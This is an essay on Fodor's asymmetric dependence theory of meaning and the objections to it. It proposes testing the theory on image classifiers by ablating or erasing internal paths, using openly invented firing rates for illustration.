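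This reasoning also favoured the pixel pattern over the horse. Fodor accepts it for smoke and fire, but he needs the reply about endless lists to reject it for patterns and animals.

The example also starts with a word, which everybody agrees has a meaning. Rønning objects that Fodor assumes, without justification, that only symbols are candidates for meaning. A lock shows why the assumption needs justifying. Suppose a lock opens with its original key and also with a badly filed copy. If a locksmith rearranged the pins so that the key no longer worked, the copy would probably stop working too. But the locksmith could make the lock more precise, so that the copy failed and the key still worked. The lock seems to meet all three conditions, so its being open should mean "the original key", and the copy should make it misrepresent, yet most people would say that an open lock doesn't represent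 anything.

Fodor could answer that a lock isn't a symbol, but he would then have to say what a symbol is without mentioning meaning. Seager (1993), in *Fodor's Theory of Content*, argues that the theory neither selects the right cause nor avoids making everything meaningful. Meeting Fodor's conditions would therefore be poor evidence that a direction in a network represents anything. The conditions are more useful for choosing between "horse" and "horse or cow at night" when there is already some other reason to think the direction represents something.

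### Which possibility is nearest

(H) is about what would happen if horses didn't make the direction fire, but it leaves out why they wouldn't. Putnam thinks an ordinary speaker who heard a similar counterfactual about cats and the word "cat" would ask "What situation do you have in mind?" If the answer is one in which the word means something else, Fodor has used meaning to explain meaning. If there is no answer, it is unclear what would make the counterfactual true. Fodor defends his use of counterfactuals by pointing out that sciences such as geology use them too. Putnam agrees, but argues that even in those sciences, people decide which possibilities are relevant by considering what the speaker had in mind.

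Mariano reports a related objection from Ned Block. The letters "cow" could have meant "tree". Trees would then cause people to produce those letters and cows wouldn't, so the letters' link with trees doesn't seem to depend on their link with cows. Fodor answered that Block had imagined two changes, one that breaks the link with cows and another that creates a link with trees. A world with only the first change is closer to the actual world, and in it nothing causes people to produce the letters.

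This is a good answer to Block, but Mariano points out that some independent links already exist. Somebody might write "cow" because they remember seeing it carved on a tree. The letters also occur in "cowage", the name of a plant, so the plant would cause people to write them even if cows did not. These examples work because the theory has to pick out symbols by their physical form, before they have any meaning. The theory would also have to pick out a direction in a network before it has any meaning, and interference from other stored features could give that direction a link that has nothing to do with horses.

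Boghossian asks how to determine which possibility is nearest. He uses a standard philosophical example, XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Fodor argued that more would have to change for people to say "water" only of XYZ than for them to say it only of real water. In both cases, people would need to be able to tell the liquids apart, but in the XYZ case they would also have to give up their intention to use "water" for the same kind of liquid as their local samples.

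Boghossian replies that the two ways of telling the liquids apart needn't be equally easy. Perhaps a tiny change in our noses would make XYZ stink, while making real water unmistakable would require enormous changes to us and our surroundings. If nearness is measured in purely physical terms, the possibility in which people use "water" only of XYZ could then be nearer. Fodor could give the change of intention more weight, but an intention is a state with content, and content is what he was trying to explain. This seems to me the most serious objection, because the reply to Cummins also depends on an order of nearness. The floodlight example makes that order plausible for one cow, but it doesn't provide a general way to measure nearness.

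Boghossian also argues that Fodor's theory resembles the ones it was meant to replace. Dretske looked for a situation in which only the right thing can cause the state. Asymmetric dependence seems to require one too, namely the nearest possible situation in which the state has only one kind of cause. Fodor replied that his situations break actual laws and so could never occur. Boghossian grants the difference but doubts that anyone could describe such a situation without mentioning beliefs. A person might take a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because they believe that Australia has no currawongs, or because the Pope said it was a magpie. The description would have to exclude every belief that could have this effect. The objection is strong for people but much weaker for an image classifier that has no such beliefs.

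### Where the theory stands

Asymmetric dependence is still a standard theory in the field, but it is not generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix content from the rest, and that every attempt risks assuming meaning somewhere. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) argued in *Robustness without asymmetry* that Fodor's conditions were not sufficient for content. Alberto Voltolini reached a similar conclusion in *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998).

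Egan, in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that any causal or teleological theory gives a state content as definite as people assume. Whatever relation a state has to cows, it also has to attached cow parts and to brief stages in the lives of cows. No cow appears without these, so it is hard to see how the state's link to one could break while its links to the others remained.

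Some philosophers still work on the theory. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, criticises the wider view behind it, arguing among other things that it deprives content of the causal role one would expect. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, focuses on asymmetric dependence as an answer to the disjunction problem and treats it as central to Fodor's theory of representation.

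Artiga (2012) describes a theory of Jesse Prinz's that combines Fodor's ideas with Dretske's. On this theory, a concept means horses if it is a law that the concept varies with horses, and if horses were its *incipient cause*, meaning that they first caused the concept to form. If a network never processed a night cow during training, the incipient cause condition would be a reason to exclude night cows from the content. It would help less in excluding pixel patterns, because every horse in the training set came with one.

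## Testing asymmetric dependence by intervening on a network

Fodor could only imagine what would happen if horses stopped making somebody think of horses, but a researcher can break the link in a copy of a network and run the same pictures through the copy and the original. Both of Fodor's counterfactuals can be tested this way. (H) is true if the direction stops firing on night cows once horses can't make it fire, and (C) is false if the direction still fires on horses once night cows can't make it fire.

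Nobody seems to have published a test of asymmetric dependence in a neural network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) examines evidence from interventions about what language models represent. Goldstein and Levinstein use interventions to check another of Fodor's requirements, that a representation must affect what the system does. That check involves changing an activation and observing what happens afterwards. Asymmetric dependence concerns how horses and cows cause the activation, so a researcher testing it has to disrupt something earlier in the network. The protocol below is only a proposal, and its firing rates are invented.

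### Two cuts and four outcomes

The test has five steps:

1. Fix a threshold, and measure how often the direction fires on pictures of horses and on pictures of cows at night.
2. Find the smallest change to the network that stops the direction firing on horses. The change must come before the direction, because deleting the direction itself would break every link at once.
3. Keep that change in place and measure the night cows again.
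4. Undo it, find the smallest change that stops the direction firing on night cows, and measure the horses again.
5. Make random changes of the same size, and try the network on unrelated pictures, to check that the cuts did not simply do general damage.

Steps 2 and 4 require the smallest change because Fodor's counterfactuals are about the nearest possibility, and Boghossian doubted that anyone could identify it. In a network, we can measure the size of a change by counting the disabled connections or adding up the changes to the weights. These measures may disagree, and nothing in the network determines which is right, so his objection still has some force. But a result that holds under several measures is harder to dismiss than a guess about how people's noses might have been different.

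| Horse link cut: do night cows still make it fire? | Night-cow link cut: do horses still make it fire? | Content supported | Firing on a night cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | "Horse" | An error |
| Yes | No | "Cow at night" | Correct, but firing on a horse is an error |
| Yes | Yes | "Horse or cow at night" | Correct |
| No | No | Neither alone, but perhaps something they share, such as "horse-like outline" | Undecided between the two |

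Testing the disjunction doesn't require a third cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that breaking the law that dogs or foxes cause a state needn't break the law that dogs do, since dogs alone might still cause it.

The bottom row is likely to be common with lookalikes. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* mentions a neural state that fires for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also for pictures of an impersonator. If the impersonator has only her hairstyle, the state might respond to the real actress's hairstyle, face and voice, and breaking the hairstyle link alone could stop it firing for the impersonator but not for her. With a perfect impersonator, any change inside the system that stopped the state firing for one woman would stop it firing for the other. The test therefore gives less support for calling the firing an error as the impersonation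 improves, although people would usually say that a perfect impersonator had fooled them.

### An example with invented firing rates

Suppose the horse direction receives input along two paths, one from parts of the network that detect a horse-like outline and one from parts that detect a mane. Input from either path is usually enough to push the direction's activation over the threshold. Horses normally activate both paths, but cows at night activate only the outline path.

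| Paths disabled | Firings on 1,200 horses | Firings on 50 night cows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Outline | 888 (74%) | 2 (4%) |
| Mane | 912 (76%) | 40 (80%) |
| Outline and mane | 36 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
| Two chosen at random | 948 (79%) | 40 (80%) |

The smallest intervention that stops the direction from firing on cows is disabling the outline path, which leaves 888 of the original 960 firings on horses (92.5 percent). Stopping it from firing on horses requires disabling both paths, which leaves only one of the 40 firings on cows (2.5 percent). The cow link therefore depends on the horse link and not the other way round, so the direction means "horse" and its firings on cows are errors.

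Studies should report both percentages, not just the difference between them. A difference near zero could mean that both links survive, which supports a disjunctive content, or that neither does, which makes the test inconclusive.

The example also suggests a general rule. Suppose any one path is enough to make the direction fire. Stopping the horses then means closing every path that horses use, and this stops the cows too if they have no other path. Asymmetric dependence on horses therefore requires

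cows' paths ⊂ horses' paths

where ⊂ means that the cows' paths are some but not all of the horses' paths. If both kinds of animal use exactly the same paths, each link depends on the other. If each has a path of its own, the links are independent.

This rule gives a reasonable result for the classifier that recognised horse photographs by copyright tags, riders or hurdles. A sports car with a tag pasted on triggered the "horse" response through only one of the several paths that horse photographs used. This supports "horse" as the content and makes the response to the car an error. But if every horse photograph had depended on the tag alone, the test would have been inconclusive.

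The two paths also show why a researcher can't just disable one thing at a time. Cutting the outline path removes 72 firings on horses and cutting the mane path removes 48, but cutting both removes 924, far more than the sum of 120. In the terms of *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), the paths are not *disjoint*, because the effect of changing both can't be predicted from the effects of changing each alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* similarly argues that interpretability methods based on counterfactuals can entirely miss some causes when several are each sufficient for an effect.

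Yetman likewise warns that a component may contribute to a behaviour even if disabling it doesn't change the behaviour. The protocol partly guards against this problem by requiring horses to stop causing the activation. If they don't, the researcher has missed a path and must keep looking. The search can be long, since 20 possible paths have more than a million combinations. Harding describes a method by Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) that might shorten it. They train probes while setting random parts of the activation to zero, so that a probe learns to use other copies of the information instead of relying on one.

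### Present links and past ones

Fodor's condition concerns present dependence, and not every way of cutting a link tests this.

| Way of cutting | What it changes | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling internal paths | Some activations, while the weights stay the same | Present dependence |
| Erasing a property | The activations that carry information about it | Present dependence, if the erasure removes what the network was using |
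| Adversarial training | The weights, through training on altered pictures | A different network, which may have learned something new |
| Retraining without horses | The training set, and so all the weights | Learning history |

Disabling a path is the closest match to Fodor's condition. Geiger and colleagues explain that holding a variable at a fixed value severs its dependence on everything that normally determines it. This involves no learning, and the researcher can restore the path immediately. The repair for bird feeders disabled a path in this way. It hardly lowered ordinary accuracy, so the classifier's responses to hummingbirds and other intended objects mostly didn't depend on the spurious features. Nobody made the second cut, which would block the response to hummingbirds to test whether the classifier still responded to feeders.

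The researcher has to choose a value at which to hold the path. A neuron may never be at zero in practice, even though zero is the obvious choice. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use the neuron's median activation on examples that lack the property. They worked with computer-drawn trains whose types are defined by known rules, such as that a train with both a passenger car and a reinforced car is a war train, and that all war trains are "type A". Their network had about two million neurons and identified type A trains with about 99 percent accuracy.

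For each of four properties, they chose between 11 and 21 neurons and set each one to its median value for trains with the property or for trains without it. The network's answer then matched what the rules required in 91 to 100 percent of test cases. This suggests that intervening on a few well-chosen neurons can work, at least in a network trained on simple drawings. But they measured the network's final answers, whereas the test for asymmetric dependence would measure whether another activation still fires.

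### Erasing "horse" from the activations

A researcher who doesn't know the paths could try to erase everything the earlier activations encode about horses. A common method is *iterative nullspace projection*. The researcher trains a linear probe for horses, removes the part of every activation that the probe uses, and trains another probe on what remains. They repeat this until new probes do no better than guessing. If each *R*<sub>i</sub> picks out the part used by one probe, the method replaces an activation *x* with

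*x*′ = *x* − (*R*<sub>0</sub> + *R*<sub>1</sub> + ... + *R*<sub>n</sub>)*x*

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this method on a task where they knew what the right answer depended on. Language models had to judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun phrase replaced. "I saw a horse" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see a horse" doesn't imply "I didn't see an animal". The right answer therefore depends on how the two noun phrases are related and on whether the rest of the sentence reverses the direction of the inference.

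When Rozanova and colleagues erased information about the rest of the sentence from one model, the accuracy of probes for that information fell from 87.7 to 41.4 percent, but the model's accuracy on the task hardly changed, from 79.8 to 79.7 percent. Erasing both kinds of information together made no real difference either. Even erasing the correct answer lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, though it lowered another model's by 16.5 points. The researchers suspect that the method removed too few of the activations' many directions.

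So in the horse test, a failed probe is not enough to show that the link between horses and the direction is gone. Suppose a researcher erased "horse", confirmed that a probe could no longer find it, and saw that night cows still made the direction fire. They might conclude that the cow link was independent, even though horses were still making the direction fire too. Measuring the firings on horses again would reveal the mistake. Rozanova and colleagues also tried keeping only the directions that the probes had found and discarding everything else, which they found more informative about what the model used.

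Erasure can also remove too much. Harding notes that if the directions for two properties overlap, projecting out one can change the other. Suppose an earlier layer encodes "horse" along (1, 0) and "large animal" along (0.8, 0.6), and a cow seen at night produces the activation (1, 1). Its value for "large animal" is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Erasing "horse" changes the activation to (0, 1), which lowers the value for "large animal" to 0.6. If the cow had been making the later layer's horse direction fire through "large animal", with a threshold of 1 on that value, the firing would stop. The cow link would then seem to depend on the horse link, even though the firing stopped only because the two properties' directions overlap.

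An intervention can also reverse information instead of deleting it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, had BERT fill in a missing verb in sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The verb should be "is", because its subject is the skater and it falls outside the clause about the officers. They found eight directions in BERT's activations that distinguished words inside such clauses from words outside them. To make the activation encode the blank as inside or outside the clause, they reversed its components along those directions where necessary and multiplied them by four.

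All of BERT's layers encoded whether a word was inside the clause, but changing this information affected the choice of verb as English grammar would predict only in the middle layers. This kind of intervention would suit the case of the cow seen at night. If the earlier layers had encoded the cow as a horse, reversing "horse" to "not a horse" should stop the direction from firing, but if the cow activated the direction by some other path, the firing should continue. The researcher would still have to check for overlap between properties, since reversing one can disturb another, just as erasing it can.

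### What retraining can tell us

Retraining a network without any pictures of horses breaks the link between horses and the activation in the wrong sense, because it changes what the network learns rather than what the trained network does. If Pavlov had trained his dogs without food, they would never have salivated at the bell. The bell's effect would then have seemed to depend on food, even though in a trained dog it no longer did. Retraining could likewise make the response to cows at night seem to depend on the response to horses merely because the network learned about horses first.

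It is also unclear which activation to measure in the retrained network. Training from different starting weights can arrange features differently, so the original network's horse direction may not represent anything in the retrained one. One could train a new probe on pictures of horses, but that would use the pictures that retraining was meant to exclude.

Adversarial training raises a milder version of the same difficulty. If a researcher starts from the existing weights and trains for only a few steps, the result may be close enough to the original network to provide evidence about the original's present links. A network trained adversarially from the beginning is a different network. In either case, the odd link may disappear because the network has acquired something new, such as a response to horns that cancels the response to the outline. Its disappearance is still relevant to (C),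 the question of whether horses would cause the activation if cows didn't, but only if the new network is a near enough possibility.

### Two experiments that come close

Judging by their results, two of the experiments on adversarial examples resemble the two halves of the test, though neither was designed to test Fodor's theory.

One intervention is adversarial training, which weakens the odd link. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack's success rate on correctly classified photographs from 100 percent to about 22 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. So across the ten classes, the link with the intended objects mostly remained when training weakened the odd link.

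Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost more ordinary accuracy, 12 points, yet hardly any more of its neurons matched objects in adversarial images than before. The intervention had therefore barely worked on individual neurons. The CIFAR-10 results concern only the final label, so they can't show whether any particular direction stopped firing for the wrong things.

Even if an intervention cuts the odd link perfectly and horses still activate the direction, the content could be either "horse" or a disjunction of two independent causes. To choose between them, one has to cut the intended link and check whether the odd cause still activates the direction.

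The experiment with shifted labels comes close to cutting the link between the network's activation and visible shapes. The network trained on altered frogs labelled "horse" and altered horses labelled "ship" still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it had learned to respond to invisible patterns without learning to respond to visible shapes in the intended way. If retraining is an acceptable way to cut a link, the pattern link doesn't depend on the shape link. Together with the results of adversarial training, this suggests that the two links are independent, and that "horse shape or horse pattern" might be the right content for an ordinary network's activation. Classifying an altered frog that contains the horse pattern as "horse" would then not be an error.

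However, the experiment cut the link with horse shapes but not the link with horses. The network still answered "horse" to photographs of real horses much more often than chance, because those photographs contain the invisible pattern. An ordinary network probably responds to both shape and pattern in horses, but only to the pattern in an altered frog. If so, by the rule about paths, the frog link depends asymmetrically on the horse link, and the frog is an error after all.

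The same facts about a network can therefore support either verdict, depending on whether the rival contents are kinds of animal or properties of pictures. Fodor's theory usually deals with things like horses and cows, which favours a verdict of error. But he would need a reason to prefer animals to patterns, and his reply about endless lists of patterns is weak for an image classifier. Retraining also can't show how shape and pattern were connected in the original network, so the experiment is only suggestive on either reading.

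### Cuts that create the result

An intervention can also produce a dependence that wasn't there. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this can happen in *subspace patching*, where a researcher replaces an activation's value along one direction with its value from another input. The replacement can activate a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

Suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for horses and night cows and 0 for empty fields, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary picture, but would affect the horse direction if it changed. Pictures of horses and night cows activate the horse direction through a separate path, which gives it a value of 1.2, just over its threshold of 1.

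1. The researcher looks for a direction that separates horses from fields and settles on the diagonal, which mixes the two numbers equally. It separates them perfectly, because the first number does.
2. To cut the horse link, they replace the horse's value along the diagonal with an empty field's value, which is 0. This turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5).
3. The second number has never been −0.5 before. It lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.7, and the horse direction goes quiet.
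4. They do the same to a night cow and get the same result.

The intervention stopped the direction from firing through a route that had played no part in its response to any picture, so it only looks as though cutting the horse link made the cow link fail too. The first number played no part in either link. Setting only that number to 0 would have left both kinds of firing unchanged, which is a useful check when one knows how the parts are stored. In a real network, one usually has to try a smaller or differently aimed cut and see whether the result holds.

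Dormant routes are part of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, and that only some of these shifts are harmless. The paper reduces the risk by adapting a training loss that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. For the horse test, a simple precaution would be to compare every altered activation with those from ordinary pictures and distrust any result that appears only when the two are far apart.

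Cutting as close to the horse direction as possible would also help. Harding notes that the strange effects of an unusual activation can build up over later layers, and that back-up mechanisms can hide a real effect. She suggests looking at how an intervention changes each later layer in turn, instead of waiting for the final output. This is easier here because the test's result is whether a single direction fires, and that direction may be only a layer or two after the cut.

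### Two descriptions of one network

Even without unusual routes, the result can depend on how the researcher describes the activations. Suppose a network stores two numbers. The first, *h*, is 1 if the picture shows a horse, and the second, *c*, is 1 if it shows a cow at night. No picture shows both. The direction fires when *h* + *c* is at least 1.

Setting *h* to 0 stops the horses but not the cows, and setting *c* to 0 stops the cows but not the horses. The links are independent, which supports "horse or cow at night". But one can describe the same activations with two other numbers:

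*u* = *h* + *c*

*v* = *c*

The direction now fires when *u* is at least 1. Changing *v* alone has no effect, so the only way to stop the direction from firing for cows is to lower *u*, which also stops it from firing for horses. Although the network hasn't changed, each link now seems to depend on the other, and the obvious content is whatever *u* stands for, perhaps "horse-like animal".

Allowing only simple descriptions wouldn't avoid this, because both of these are linear. A better reason for preferring *h* and *c* is that setting *u* to 0 for a cow, while *v* stays at 1, makes *h* equal to −1, which no picture produces. The check for unnatural activations would catch this case, but not every case, since other pictures might produce the odd combination.

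The problem becomes much worse if any translation between an algorithm's variables and the network's activations is allowed. One algorithm might identify horses and night cows separately, while another might first check for a horse and count some cows as horses. If both give the same answers as the network, the theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* implies that, under its mild assumptions, some translation would make either one fit. A researcher who searched hard enough could then find a "horse variable" that supported whichever dependence they wanted.

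Geiger and colleagues think that such translations count as causal explanations if the only aim is to control the network's present behaviour. They expect more of an explanation when the aim is to predict what the network will do with new inputs, and they suggest that variables closer to how the network works will predict better. They also warn that a method may find a variable that exists only for the narrow set of inputs used to find it. The researcher should therefore choose the cuts on one set of pictures and measure the results on another, including cows at dusk or in fog as well as more cows at night. A contrived description would probably fail on the second set, although two sensible descriptions could both succeed and still conflict.

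### What a clear result would settle

If the test on the horse direction comes out as in the invented example, under several measures of size, with natural activations and on new pictures, that would be good evidence that night cows make the direction fire only by paths that horses also use. This would be useful even to someone who rejects Fodor's theory, because it would mean that disabling the outline path could remove nearly all the firings on cows and only a few on horses, and that a deer with a horse-like outline might well make the direction fire too.

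The test would not show that the direction means "horse" rather than a pattern of pixels, because such patterns activate the direction through every path that horses do. At best, it would find that the patterns' effect on the direction and the horses' effect depend on each other. If the researcher also counts patterns that no horse produces, the horses' effect may depend asymmetrically on the patterns' effect, as Fodor's critics feared.

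Computer-generated images cause a related problem. An image designed for the horse direction, like those Olah and colleagues made for their neurons, might use all the paths that horses use and several others. Under the rule about paths, the horse link would then depend on the link with such images, so every firing on a real horse would be an error.

The same thing can happen without additional paths if the researcher cuts links by weakening all of the direction's inputs together. Suppose the inputs add up to 1.2 for a night cow, 2.3 for a horse and 6 for the computer-generated image, and the threshold is 1. The direction stops firing for the cow when the inputs fall below 83 percent of their original strength, for the horse below 43 percent and for the image below 17 percent. Each weaker cause seems to depend on each stronger one, so the test only ranks the causes by strength. This crude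 method might even count as making the smallest cut, if the size of a cut is the total change to the weights.

Fodor's requirement that horses have actually caused some firings helps only a little. It excludes the computer-generated image only until somebody makes one and runs it through the network. It seems strange that doing so should turn the network's correct responses to horses into errors. One could exclude the image because the network never processed anything like it in training, or because responding to it never served a purpose. Both reasons are sensible, but they rely on the kind of history or function that Fodor hoped to do without.

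The test also could not show that the direction represents anything. A locksmith could perform the same two interventions on a lock that opens with both its original key and a badly filed copy. The result might be just as clear, even though the lock does not misrepresent either key.
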